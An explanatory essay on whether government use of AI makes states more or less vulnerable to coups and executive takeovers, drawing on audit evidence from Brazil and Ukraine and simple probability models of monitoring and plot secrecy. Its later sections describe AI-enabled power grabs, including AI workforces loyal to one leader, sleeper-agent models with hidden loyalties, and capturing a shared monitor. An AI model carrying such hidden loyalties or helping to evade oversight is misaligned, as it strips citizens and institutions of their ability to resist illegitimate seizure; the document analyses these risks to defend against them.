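# Whether AI Adoption Raises or Lowers a State's Vulnerability to Seizure of Power

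## What seizure, vulnerability and AI adoption mean here

A seizure of power is the taking or keeping of control of a state by illegitimate means. Soldiers or a sitting leader can do it, and in principle so can a private group. The people who would normally stop them work in courts, legislatures, audit offices and newsrooms, or are soldiers and clerks who refuse to cooperate. Governments are now putting artificial intelligence (AI) into many of these offices, which could help the people there notice and block a power grab, but could also give a would-be usurper a quick way around them. No published study appears to measure directly which effect is larger, so the argument relies on evidence from related subjects such as surveillance and protest. Several terms in the argument also have more than one meaning.

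### One system, two users

Suppose a government gives one AI system access to its payments, personnel files and police data. Officials type questions in ordinary language, and the system searches all the records at once. With the right permissions, it can also take actions such as withholding a payment or suspending a staff account. An ordinary government could already obtain software like this.

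An auditor at the national audit office can use the system to find every large payment to a firm less than a year old, and to check which of those firms have directors related to serving officers. She can also ask whether any unit stationed near the capital got a new commander outside the usual promotion round, and whether anyone in the police has been looking up judges' home addresses. Each answer is held by a different ministry, and without the system she might need months of letters to get them all. With it, she could detect in an afternoon a conspiracy that spreads its preparations across ministries so that no single office sees the whole.

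Suppose a man in the president's office, who wants the president to stay on after a term limit, has an account on the same system. He asks which officers near the capital are in debt and which have complained in writing about their orders. He holds back the constitutional court's budget for a "technical review". Before the system arrived, he would have needed a treasury clerk to do that, and the clerk might have refused or called a newspaper. He also reads the log of past queries, learns what the auditor suspects, and suspends her account.

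The software is the same in both stories, but they differ in who may log in, who can change permissions, and whether anybody outside the president's office keeps a copy of the log. A system like this is a control point, meaning a system, account, supplier or database through which one person or group can direct or disable many state functions. The opposite arrangement is distributed monitoring, meaning oversight by several bodies that do not depend on one another or on the same AI system. If the audit office ran its own software on its own copy of the payment records, the man in the president's office could not switch it off, though he might still cut off new data.

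### Three kinds of seizure and their defenders

A coup against the government is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other insiders to remove the sitting leadership. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, built a widely used list of such events. An event can qualify without any deaths, but the target must be the chief executive, so a revolt by Nepalese police over bad food rations was only a mutiny. The plotters must also come from inside the state, so the Tanzanian army's overthrow of Idi Amin in 1979 does not count.

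The defenders here are the incumbent, the commanders who stay loyal, and the soldiers who stay in barracks. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explained how coups work to Daniel Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and do not want to shoot one another. A plotter therefore tries to convince every unit that all the others have already joined the coup, which is why coups so often begin at the radio station. A small part of an army can win this way even if most of the army disagrees, so long as the majority does not know that it is a majority. Much of the defence depends on how fast officers can find out what other officers think.

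In an executive takeover, a sitting leader illegitimately removes the limits on his or her own power, either suddenly or gradually. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) lists 147 sudden takeovers, usually known as self-coups, between 1950 and 2022, and another 90 candidates that did not fully meet its criteria. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023) more broadly includes leader-driven expansions of power in both democracies and autocracies, and lists 495 events under 279 leaders from 1918 to 2019. The two counts differ in both period and definition, and gradual takeovers are hard to date. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which he describes as a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century and an authoritarian state by 2020, with no obvious day when it changed.

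Courts, the legislature, auditors, the press, civil servants and voters defend against this kind of seizure. A leader who seizes power in steps attacks these defenders first, by filling the courts with loyalists or dismissing the auditors, and may use some legal provision to take each step. The definition is based on legitimacy because a test of legality alone would miss many of these steps.

A private group could also seize power, most plausibly the leadership of an AI company whose systems the state has come to depend on. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) lists such leaders among the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI. In this case the president and the generals would be defenders, alongside the courts, regulators, rival suppliers and the company's own staff. None of the datasets above would contain such an event. Powell and Thyne require insiders and exclude cases led by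 mercenaries, while Goldsmith, like Baturo and Tolstrup, counts only seizures by sitting leaders. Anyone looking there for a historical base rate will find no cases, but that results from the coding rules and isn't evidence that the risk is low.

These kinds of seizure can overlap. A president may close parliament with the army's help, or a company may back one faction of a government against another. The analysis depends on who is trying to take control and who could still refuse.

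### Whose vulnerability

From here on, "vulnerability" means how likely a seizure of power would be to succeed if someone tried it. Whether lower vulnerability is good depends on whose position has become safer.

An AI system that reads officers' messages, tracks their movements and alerts the president's office to anything odd makes it harder for generals to plot. It also helps the president identify a general who would refuse an order to surround the supreme court, and replace him before giving it. Adopting the system therefore makes the country less vulnerable to a coup against the government but more vulnerable to an executive takeover. Conversely, a rule that two separate authorities must approve any order to armed drones protects parliament from the president, but it might also slow the president's response to a real mutiny.

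This ambiguity affects how one reads research. Powell and Thyne reasonably removed 52 self-coups from their list because these are a different phenomenon. If a study using their data found that a technology makes coups fail more often, it would show that the technology protects incumbents, but not whether it makes citizens safer. In a dictatorship, protecting the incumbent can conflict with protecting citizens, because the definition of seizure includes *keeping* control by illegitimate means, as a dictator whom nobody can remove does. Any claim that AI adoption raises or lowers vulnerability therefore has to specify the kind of seizure.

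### Vulnerability is separate from the chance of an attempt

How often seizures happen depends on two things, and a simple identity keeps them apart:

P(seizure) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Vulnerability is the second factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Imagine one country with a 10% chance of an attempt in a given decade and a 50% chance that the attempt works, and another with a 50% chance of an attempt and a 10% chance that it works. Seizures are equally likely in both, at 5%. But the first country is five times as vulnerable, and it would be in much more danger if something like a lost war or a disputed election made attempts more common.

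Measuring the second factor means recording failures as well as successes. Powell and Thyne count an attempt as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By that rule the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed, because its leaders displaced Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments have a motive to invent them. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois does record thwarted conspiracies, but separately from failed attempts.

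That coding choice matters a great deal when assessing AI's effect. If the auditor in the example spots the payments and the plotters go home, no overt attempt takes place. She has lowered the count of attempts, but the measured success rate may not change. Plotters also tend to move when they think they will win, so the success rate among real attempts is probably higher than it would be for an attempt on a random day. If AI makes a state visibly harder to capture, plotters with weaker chances give up first, which could raise the observed success rate even as the state gets safer. A study that reports only the number of attempts or only the success rate can therefore mislead, even with good data.

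### Adoption, capability, readiness and institutions

AI adoption here means the use of AI in a country's government, security forces, oversight bodies and civil society. It differs from AI capability, which is the ability to build advanced AI systems. A country with no AI industry can run its tax office and police on foreign software, and the supplier may then be a control point, while ministries in a country with a leading AI company may barely use its products. The distinction matters most for private seizure, where the danger depends on both what a company can build and how far the state relies on it.

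Country rankings of "AI readiness" generally measure preconditions for adoption, such as skills, data, computing power and a national strategy, rather than adoption itself. A state that has these may still adopt little AI, and one that lacks them may adopt a great deal of it badly. Readiness also leaves out who uses the AI, which decided the example above, where it mattered whether the system was used by the audit office or by the president's staff. For this reason, the definition of adoption includes civil society, such as journalists who use AI to read leaked contracts, as well as opposition parties.

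Institutional strength is the ability of courts, legislatures, auditors, media and the civil service to constrain those in power. It differs from state capacity, which is the ability to carry out policy. A government that collects every tax and answers every emergency call has high capacity, but its courts may all be too afraid to rule against it. AI that speeds up administration raises capacity more or less directly. It is much less clear whether it also makes institutions better able to constrain those in power, and much of the disagreement starts with that question.

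One common measure of institutional strength comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of country experts to rate political institutions. It scores legislative and judicial constraints on the executive from 0 to 1, and these scores can change quickly. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts legislative constraints in the United States at 0.86 in 2024 and 0.61 in 2025, while judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. It also reports that the president dismissed independent inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, at 17 or more agencies. The ratings are expert judgements and can be disputed, but a government can lose its overseers in less time than it takes to install a large computer system, so the institutions that approve a system may not be the ones that supervise it.

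### Why an index needs a sign

A composite index combines several indicators into a single score for each country. The Human Development Index, for example, combines life expectancy, education and income per head. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) sets out the usual procedure. The designer starts from a theory of the thing to be measured, picks indicators, puts them on a common scale, weights them and combines them. According to the handbook, the result depends more on the modeller's craft than on agreed scientific rules.

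Before combining indicators into an index, the designer has to decide which way each one points, which statisticians call its polarity. GDP, for example, has positive polarity in an index of development because more of it means more development (Mazziotta 2024). As Mazziotta and Pareto (2013) explain in *Methods for Constructing Composite Indices*, the designer accounts for polarity when putting the indicators on a common scale, so that a rise in any rescaled indicator raises the index. An indicator *x* with positive polarity is usually rescaled as (*x* − min) / (max − min), where min and max are its lowest and highest values. An indicator with negative polarity is rescaled as (max − *x*) / (max − min), which turns a high value into a low one.

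Most components of a vulnerability index clearly raise or lower the score. Hardly anyone would dispute, for example, that weak courts raise it. AI adoption is harder to classify. The table shows two invented countries, a vulnerability score that is the plain average of two components, and what happens when the designer reverses the sign of adoption.

| | Weakness of institutions | AI adoption | Score if adoption adds risk | Score if adoption reduces risk |
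|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Country B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Changing the sign on adoption reverses the ranking, even though the facts about both countries stay the same. A is clearly more vulnerable with one sign, and B is more vulnerable by a wider margin with the other. Leaving adoption out is also a choice, since it treats the effect as zero. Averaging the indicators creates another problem because, as Mazziotta and Pareto point out, it lets a good value on one indicator make up for a bad value on another. A country with excellent courts and one unguarded control point could therefore receive an ordinary score.

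### Four positions

People can hold any of four views about the sign, and they differ on specific points.

1. Adoption adds risk. Every function that moves into software removes some people who could have refused an order, and it tends to create control points. Good courts may slow this down without reversing it. Someone who holds this view has to explain why the auditor's gains are always smaller than the usurper's.
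2. Adoption reduces risk. Seizures depend on secrecy and on confusion about who supports whom, and AI makes records easier to search and lies easier to check. Here the burden is to show that the auditor keeps her access once somebody powerful wants it gone.
3. The sign depends on institutions. Where a president obeys court rulings, AI mostly strengthens oversight. Where courts are tame, the same purchase mostly strengthens the president. This view needs the strength of institutions to stay roughly stable while adoption goes on.
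4. The sign depends on who holds the systems. What counts is whether auditors, legislators, opposition parties and journalists have AI of their own, from suppliers that the executive does not control, or whether one office holds the only account.

The last two views are easy to confuse, but they make opposite predictions in some cases. One country might have respected courts but an AI system only in the president's office, while another has feeble courts but good systems in the audit office, the opposition and several newspapers. Someone who thinks institutions decide the matter expects adoption to make the first country less vulnerable and the second more vulnerable. Someone who thinks it depends on who holds the systems expects the reverse. Real countries will rarely differ this clearly, because a strong legislature is more likely to insist on its own access, and that overlap will make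 the two views hard to tell apart in data.

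## How AI can help defenders detect a power grab

The auditor in the earlier example could catch the plot with a few questions because somebody had recorded the payments and changes of command, software could read those records across ministries, and the odd entries stood out from thousands of ordinary ones. Her finding then had to reach someone who had the authority to act and whom the plotters did not control. AI mainly helps defenders read the records and, to a lesser degree, spot the odd entries. The other steps depend on laws and people, and a plot can succeed if any step fails.

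### From a record to a response

Plotters who meet in private houses and pay in cash leave no record for software to read. Governments also exempt some of their own activity from scrutiny. In Ukraine, official monitoring of public purchasing does not cover defence framework agreements, according to *Public Procurement 2025*, a review by the Ukrainian branch of the anti-corruption group Transparency International. Security concerns may justify the exemption, but those contracts would be the most useful ones for spotting unusual military purchases.

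False alarms are a serious problem because seizures are so rare. Suppose a government produces 10,000 personnel and payment files in a year and one belongs to a plot. A screening model that catches 90% of files that belong to a plot and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 100 innocent files and, probably, the right one. An auditor who opens a flagged file at random has roughly a 1% chance of finding the plot. That is manageable if each check takes an hour, but if each check means questioning a general, people will stop listening to her long before she reaches the right file.

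An alert also has to reach someone with the authority to act on it. Ukraine's State Audit Service, the main supervisor of public purchasing, has no authority to check whether the prices of materials in building tenders match the market. According to TI Ukraine's *Who Checks Material Prices in Construction Tenders*, analysts at DOZORRO, the organisation's procurement watchdog, examined more than 600 such tenders and found signs of inflated prices in half of them. They could only write to the buyers, most of whom replied that experts had already approved the estimates.

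The chance that monitoring stops a plot is a product, in which each factor is conditional on the ones before it:

P(stopped) = P(recorded) × P(read) × P(flagged) × P(reaches an independent body) × P(body acts)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plot has a 70% chance of leaving a record, a reader has a 60% chance of flagging that record, the warning has an 80% chance of reaching someone who can act, and that person has a 30% chance of acting. Human auditors who read 5% of records would then stop about 0.5% of plots. AI that read 95% of records would raise this to 9.6%, but about nine in ten plots would still go unstopped. Reading the last 5% of records would add only half a percentage point, while doubling the chance that someone acts would double the share of plots stopped.

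### What audits achieved in Brazil

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on detecting coups. The closest good evidence concerns theft by mayors, and it comes from human auditors. In 2003 Brazil created a comptroller's office, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), which began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) describes the procedure. The CGU randomly selects projects, such as building a school or buying medicine, from those the town received federal money for over the previous three or four years. It sends 10 to 15 auditors for a week or two to examine the accounts and check, for example, that the school was built. It then publishes a report online and sends copies to the federal audit court, prosecutors, the federal police and the town's own legislature.

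By February 2015 the CGU had audited 1,949 municipalities, some of them more than once. Avis and colleagues compared towns that the CGU was auditing for the first time with towns it had audited before. Because a lottery determined which towns had been audited before, the difference between the groups measures the earlier audit's effect. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited towns, and their likelihood of later legal action was about 20% higher. The peer-reviewed version, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), gives the same two figures.

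The second figure is an increase from a low base. *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, reports an increase of 0.5 percentage points over a rate of 3% in the comparison towns. The audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as misfiled documents. When the CGU audited a town, corruption also fell in neighbouring towns, by 7.5% in those with AM radio and by 10.4% in those with local television, but the researchers found no such effect in those without local media.

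Fear of the law seems to explain most of the fall in corruption. In the 2016 working paper's model, 94% of the fall came from costs other than losing an election, while J-PAL attributes nearly 72% to the legal effect, mostly in towns with a judiciary district. Both estimates come from a model, whereas the 8% comes directly from the lottery. In simulations with the same model, Avis and colleagues found that a 5% rise in those non-electoral costs would cut corruption by about 20%. A rise of 5 percentage points in the chance of detection would cut it by 9% among first-term mayors and by only 1% among second-term mayors. The comparison is rough because the two changes have no common unit. But second-term mayors cannot stand again, so they have little to fear from voters learning of their corruption, and a leader who intends to stop holding fair elections has even less.

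This evidence is only indirectly relevant to a seizure of power, because it shows how much officials steal when they expect an audit. That tells us more about the chance of an attempt than about the chance that an attempt succeeds. The auditors also worked for the federal government, and a mayor could not dismiss them, but a president might be able to. The CGU has the powers of a ministry, so it is part of the executive branch that an auditor of the president would need to monitor.

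### Software that reads tenders

AI might choose audit targets better than a lottery. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, trained a model to predict corruption from the budgets of Brazilian municipalities. In their simulations, audits targeted by the model found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits. Whoever controls the targeting could aim it at political opponents, but in a working-paper version they obtained similar gains under a rule that audits each party's municipalities at the same rate.

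Choosing audits by lottery still has some advantages over AI targeting, since nobody can lobby to influence the selection and the results show how common corruption is. Ukraine's State Audit Service found violations in 92% of the tenders it checked, but TI Ukraine's *Auditors Assign Too Few Inspections* points out that the auditors pre-select their tenders. The 92% figure therefore doesn't show how common violations are in the tenders they didn't select. An office that switches to AI targeting would be wise to keep some random audits, if only to find out what the model misses.

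In Brazil, the CGU and the federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU), already use software systems called ALICE to check live tenders. The CGU has 1,157 audit staff and faces about 500 tenders a day, according to *ALICE*, an account by CGU auditors Borges, Belga and colleagues. The CGU's system reads the documents, checks them against 46 government databases and applies 37 automated tests. Many of these tests are fixed text patterns or database lookups, such as checking whether the state has barred a supplier. Statistical methods and AI help to spot inflated prices. Staff switch off tests that perform badly, which has reduced false alarms, and auditors decide whether each alert is right.

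An audit that starts from an alert can take as little as 8 days, while a conventional one takes 400 on average. This compares a best case with an average, and the two kinds of audit probably differ in scope. According to the CGU's own figures, reported by the trade site Nova Lei Licitação, ALICE has led to 206 preventive audits since 2024, on purchases worth R$25.57 billion, and to R$257 million in savings.

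Detecting a power grab depends partly on who receives the alerts. ALICE had 891 users at the end of 2024, and Borges and colleagues report that 85.8% of them worked in the executive branch and 0.2%, or about two people, in the legislature. This imbalance is a serious weakness if the president's own office is arranging the payments, though it hardly matters for catching a corrupt supplier.

The audit court is a better example of an outside monitor. In a master's thesis on the court's ALICE software from 2017 to 2020, Menezes (2022) found that the court had averted R$291 million in possibly improper spending, but that few officials faced consequences for fraud or corruption as a result. In a separate review, auditors used ALICE to help check 95 tender notices for information technology. Managers withdrew or suspended 26 of them after auditors showed them the risks, and the court estimated the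 saving at R$282.5 million. The software and the auditors were good at stopping purchases, but punishment, which seems to have mattered most in the lottery audits, remained uncommon.

The newest version uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It was running as a pilot in six state and municipal audit courts and two TCU departments in November 2025, according to TCU's *ALICE 360 V2* (2025), a set of slides for other audit institutions. One program sorts purchases into categories, another compares the prices of similar items, and a third reviews the categories each week, with a human approving any change. One TCU department reported completing four investigations in three hours, when it had previously completed one in that time. In field inspections, auditors in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul confirmed overpricing that the system had identified.

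The slides are a progress report by the system's builders, with no comparison group. They give a "success rate" of 70–75% without defining it, and the same range for the step that turns scanned documents into text. An audit office could reasonably adopt the system on this evidence, but the slides don't report what share of bad contracts the system misses.

### Watchdogs outside the state

After Ukraine's 2014 revolution, civic volunteers and data experts built Prozorro, an open-source public procurement platform, and Dozorro, a community of watchdogs who flag suspicious deals to the authorities (Niewiadomska 2025, *The impact of the Prozorro procurement system on the Ukrainian economy*). In 2018 the state added 35 automatic risk indicators to Prozorro. Interfax-Ukraine (2018) reported at the launch that when an indicator is triggered, the State Audit Service decides whether to look further.

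People write the indicators that an automated audit platform uses to flag risks, and other people learn what they are. OECD OPSI's case description *Digital tools to monitor and predict risks in auditing* therefore goes too far when it calls its platform "incorruptible" because no human processes the risks. Komersant's *Strategic goals of the State Audit Service* says the procedure for updating the indicators is so inflexible that dishonest buyers can get round them. Someone planning a seizure of power would have more reason than a crooked contractor to study the indicators.

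The latest review by TI Ukraine found that the State Audit Service monitored nearly 11,000 procurements in 2025, worth an estimated 229.5 billion hryvnias. The service could not monitor purchases through the electronic catalogue, Prozorro Market, which now handles 45.3% of competitive procurements. The review also concluded that monitoring still does not focus on risks and serious violations.

Volunteers and charities cover some of the gaps. DOZORRO claims to have protected more than UAH 383 million in the first half of 2026 (TI Ukraine, *In Six Months, DOZORRO Helped the State Save Over UAH 383 Million*, 2026). That June its experts checked 92 procurements and found violations in 60. In the work described there, people compared cost estimates with market prices, so it is evidence for outside oversight rather than for AI. Buyers often dispute the figures. In one case, a school planning a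 radiation shelter dismissed the group's price sources as questionable, then ended the contract within days (TI Ukraine, *UAH 239.7 Million in Savings*). In two other cases, Kyiv prosecutors opened criminal proceedings after DOZORRO contacted them. The group can embarrass a buyer into renegotiating, but it still needs a prosecutor to take up its evidence.

Other groups already use AI for this sort of reading. Kerley, Miller and Campagnucci (2024), in *Leveraging AI for Democracy*, describe journalists who search satellite images for illegal mines and look for patterns in leaked files. They also describe Open Knowledge Brasil, which makes municipal gazettes machine-readable. Gazettes are a natural place to look for odd appointments or emergency decrees. However, George and Klaus (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, call current efforts fragmented and write that AI appears so far to have "negligibly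 fulfilled its promise" for protecting and renewing democracy.

### Detecting corruption is not detecting a coup

None of these tools looks for plots to seize power, and no published test appears to show that any of them would find one. Corruption is much easier to detect because it is common and usually involves money, so a suspicious price for concrete, for example, can be compared with the normal one. Coups are rare and vary widely, so a model has few examples to learn from, and those come from other countries and decades.

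Soldiers can take over a capital overnight, so even an eight-day audit is too slow once a coup has begun. Screening can help detect only preparations that leave a trace in official records, such as an unexplained change of commander or a security ministry's payments to a new firm. During a coup, officers in barracks need to know which units have really joined, and software that exposes forged broadcasts might help them.

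Defenders often know when an executive takeover is under way, because steps such as dismissing an inspector general are public. Software could still show that a dozen small legal changes in different ministries add up to a takeover, perhaps early enough for a court to stop the next one. Even then, the main difficulty would be getting somebody to act.

### Five monitors or one

Several monitors are much more likely than one to detect a plot if they fail in different cases. Suppose five bodies each have a 0.3 chance of detecting a given plot. If they are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the chance that at least one detects it is about 0.83. But if all five use the same AI model, and it makes the same mistakes whoever runs it, the chance of detection is still only 0.3.

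| Arrangement | Chance that at least one monitor detects the plot |
|---|---|
| Five independent monitors | 0.83 |
| Five independent monitors, after the plotter disables two | 0.66 |
| Five monitors that rely on one model | 0.30 |
| Five monitors that rely on one model, which the plotter controls | 0 |

Real arrangements will fall between complete overlap and complete independence. If the five monitors either all catch or all miss a plot in half of cases, and work independently in the rest, the chance of detection is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.83, or about 0.57. Independence also increases false alarms: if each monitor raises one in 1% of innocent cases, five independent monitors raise at least one in about 5% of them.

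A single shared model might also be much better at detecting a plot than any of five small offices working alone. If each office's monitor has a 0.3 chance of detecting the plot, the shared model needs a detection rate of 0.83 to match all five together. Suppose it reaches 0.9, but there is a 20% chance that the plotter controls it. Its overall chance of detecting the plot is then 0.72. If each of the five monitors independently faces the same 20% risk, the chance that at least one detects the plot is 0.75. The shared model does slightly worse, even though it is three times as good as any one monitor, because the plotter only has to capture one system. With a smaller risk of capture, the shared model would do better.

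The new ALICE lies partway between these cases. Each participating body runs its own copy and sets its own thresholds, but they share about 50 purchasing categories. The TCU counts this as an advantage because each new member adds to what they share, but an error in a shared category would reach every body that uses it. The TCU also compares the system's three programs to the branches of a democratic government that check one another. The comparison holds only to the extent that the programs make different mistakes, and programs built on the same language model may well make the same ones.

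Ukraine's procurement monitors are more varied. Besides the State Audit Service's indicators and DOZORRO's own calculations, the government's Agency for Restoration has 37 risk indicators, according to the agency's *Yurii Sverba, Deputy Head of the Agency for Procurement*. But these monitors largely depend on the same purchasing records, so they all miss a deal that never enters the system. Nor does anyone reliably put the findings together. The Accounting Chamber, Ukraine's state auditor, complains in *Zakupivli bez konkurenciyi ta nepovna zvitnist* that several state bodies check procurement, but the economy ministry's annual report doesn't summarize the violations they found. The auditor in the earlier example needed the combined records to see the plot. Giving full copies of those records to five bodies would be safer than giving them to one, but the data could then leak from five places.

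### The risk of not adopting

According to the parity argument, a parliament that keeps its auditors from using AI out of caution also takes a risk, because the executive, or a company that supplies it, will use AI anyway. If a ministry makes 1,000 decisions a week, for example, the audit office might be able to read 500 of them. If the ministry then adopts AI and makes 10,000, and the auditors work as hard as before, their coverage falls without any vote to weaken them, from 50% to 5%.

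Kerley and colleagues write that companies and governments with privileged access to large datasets have an advantage over civil society in building AI tools. When they use those tools to make decisions, citizens find it harder to trace how the decisions were made. Kerley and colleagues also think simpler tools are often enough. One workshop participant's organisation had used graph algorithms, which trace links between people and firms, to find corruption in procurement. An audit office may therefore not need the most advanced model to keep up.

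The argument is persuasive for adoption by auditors, courts, opposition parties and journalists, but not for adoption across the whole government, because some of that would add control points or remove officials who might refuse an order. It also assumes that oversight is limited by how much overseers can read. Even with excellent software, Ukraine's auditors would still lack the authority to challenge the price of concrete, so the parliament would do better to change the law before they adopt the software, or at least at the same time.

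### Project Glasswing and selective access

If defenders need AI, they may need it before attackers get it. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic took this approach to cybersecurity with Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for public release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access for defensive work to selected organisations, including Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase. They could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before other developers produced models with similar abilities.

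Glasswing was a cybersecurity programme, so it bears on seizures of power mainly through hacking. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups considers an attacker who disables or takes over military AI systems at a critical moment, and repairing flaws early could make such attacks harder. But finding a flaw in a browser is a different task from noticing that a minister is moving loyalists into the capital's garrison. To apply the same idea to power grabs, a developer would have to give audit offices, courts and legislatures early access to its models.

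The objection is that somebody has to choose the defenders. With Glasswing, a private company used its own criteria to decide which infrastructure was important enough to protect and whom it could trust, and it answered to no public body for the choice. A state that is not chosen may need a foreign company's permission to protect its own systems. The problem is worst if the company's own leaders might try to seize power, since they would then be choosing how well their overseers could detect the attempt. Plotters would also have a strong motive to infiltrate or pressure whoever chooses the defenders.

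Supporters of selective release can reply that the alternatives are worse. Releasing such a model to everyone gives it to attackers on the same day as defenders, and withholding it from everyone leaves the flaws in place until a less careful developer builds something similar. That is a good case for a short head start, but it does not settle who should choose the recipients. A legislature could set the criteria in advance and require a supplier to give the audit office any model it gives the executive, on the same date. Oversight bodies would still all depend on one company and be exposed to the same errors in its model, so the rule would work better if the audit office could also choose a different supplier.

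## How AI can reduce what an attacker needs

In the opening example, the shared system let the man in the president's office do without a treasury clerk, who might have demanded a written order, waited a week to act on it or told a journalist. Usurpers have always needed many people like that clerk, and this need protects a state. Such people can keep an order from taking effect by refusing it or carrying it out slowly, and if they talk, they give courts, newspapers and loyal soldiers time to respond.

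On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the army's special warfare command later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he had not carried out the order. Yoon denied giving it. The lawmakers voted the decree down within hours. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, refusals by various commanders probably prevented something much worse.

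People who seize power still need others to cooperate afterwards. Davidson gave Filan the example of a coup in Ghana, where discontent spread so widely that the soldiers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. A junta can't run the ports and collect taxes by itself. Forethought argued in its April 2025 report that sufficiently advanced AI could do that work, which would make strikes and civil disobedience far less effective.

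### Small plots keep secrets better

Suppose a plot needs *n* participants, and each has an independent chance *p* of exposing it, whether by confessing, boasting or leaving a trace. The chance that it stays secret is

P(secret) = (1 − p)^n

If each participant has a probability *p* = 0.05 of exposing a plot, one with 50 people stays secret with probability 0.95^50, or about 0.08, and one with 5 people with probability 0.95^5, or about 0.77. If AI also improves the defenders' monitoring and doubles *p* to 0.10, the plot of 5 still stays secret with probability 0.59, so the plotters gain far more from needing fewer people than they lose to the monitoring.

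| Chance that each participant exposes the plot | Plot of 50 stays secret | Plot of 5 stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.59 |
| 0.40 | almost 0 | 0.08 |

When each plotter's chance of exposing the plot, *p*, is small, the chance that *n* plotters keep it secret is about e^(−np), so secrecy depends on the product of the two numbers. Monitoring that doubles *p* therefore roughly cancels out AI that halves *n*. If monitoring raises *p* from 0.05 to 0.10, a plot that used to need 50 people is more likely to stay secret than before only if AI cuts the number to 24 or fewer. To offset a cut from 50 people to 5, monitoring would have to raise *p* to 0.40, eight times its old level.

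These numbers are invented, and real plotters are not independent of one another. Suppose half of all plots involve close comrades, each with a 1% chance of giving the plot away, and half involve wary strangers, each with a 9% chance. The average chance is still 5%, but a plot of 50 now stays secret 31% of the time and a plot of 5 stays secret 79% of the time. Small plots still have an advantage, though less of one. But someone who needs only five people can pick the five he trusts most.

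The formula also assumes that exposure stops the plot, which requires someone able and willing to act on the warning. It best fits a coup against the government, which effectively starts with recruitment and depends on surprise. A president who dismantles the courts in public has no secret plot to expose, so officials' refusal matters more. If he needs ten officials to comply and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing, the probability that all ten comply is 0.11. If AI reduces the number he needs to two, the probability rises to 0.64.

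### Staff who answer to one person

Forethought attributes the fall in the number of people an attacker needs to three risk factors: AI staff that answer to a single leader, loyalties hidden inside AI systems, and powerful capabilities that only a few people can use. Here, a system is loyal to whoever's instructions it follows when instructions conflict.

A leader can seek an obedient AI workforce openly. Forethought describes a scenario in which a government buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state argues that, as commander-in-chief, he should be able to command them, and nobody wants to delay the purchase. The builders train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. Davidson told Filan that he could not be confident that the US Constitution, read line by line, would make such an army illegal,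 although it is clearly intended to limit the president's control. According to Forethought, the only US rule governing autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, which the department could rescind at any time. No specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military.

When AI replaces an official, that person can no longer refuse an order, and can't disclose it because they no longer see it. These safeguards disappear only with deep adoption, such as when software makes treasury payments without a clerk. A clerk who uses AI as a drafting tool works faster but can still object.

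A state could become vulnerable to a coup by replacing people with AI in only a few places, since a small part of an army can be enough to carry one out. A country could keep human staff in almost every office and still be exposed if it automated the guard around parliament or the electoral commission.

The usual objection is that current AI systems are too unreliable to replace staff and that governments adopt technology slowly. This objection is still strong for soldiers, because Forethought's scenarios require machines that can fully replace troops, and its 2025 report says the danger depends on AI far more advanced than the systems of that time. The objection has weakened for office work and intelligence. Forethought cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and for targeting in the conflict with Iran. These uses show that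 armed forces adopt AI quickly, but not that they have given up the check that human staff provide, since the staff using Claude could still refuse orders.

A usurper can also tolerate more errors from AI than a public service can. A tax office that got one case in twenty wrong would cause a scandal, but a president's aide who wants a list of officers to dismiss may not care if one in twenty was in fact loyal. Mistakes are still risky for him, since an officer dismissed for no reason may start asking questions.

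### Loyalties that nobody can see

An AI system could also secretly serve someone, doing its official work and passing its tests until the time came to act on their behalf. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to attempt this, though an official or a foreign state might also try. An army can usually survive a few traitors because each has to be recruited separately, but compromising one model would compromise all its copies.

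In this case the state loses the ability to vet its AI systems, because commanders and auditors can no longer tell whom a system serves. Even people who would resist a seizure do not know there is anything to resist. Here too, the AI can do much harm only once the government or the armed forces use it widely, but it is corrupted earlier, inside the company that built it. A defence ministry that tests each product carefully on delivery could be testing a model derived from one that somebody corrupted years before. A country with no AI industry faces this danger simply by buying AI from abroad.

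Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that conceal their aims until a particular condition arises, so hidden loyalties in AI aren't pure speculation. But in 2025 Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard to slip into a prominent system unnoticed because many technical staff would be involved. The company's own engineers are therefore the first defense against hidden loyalties. If a chief executive replaces them with AI that obeys only him, the protection described above fails first inside the company and then in the state that uses its systems.

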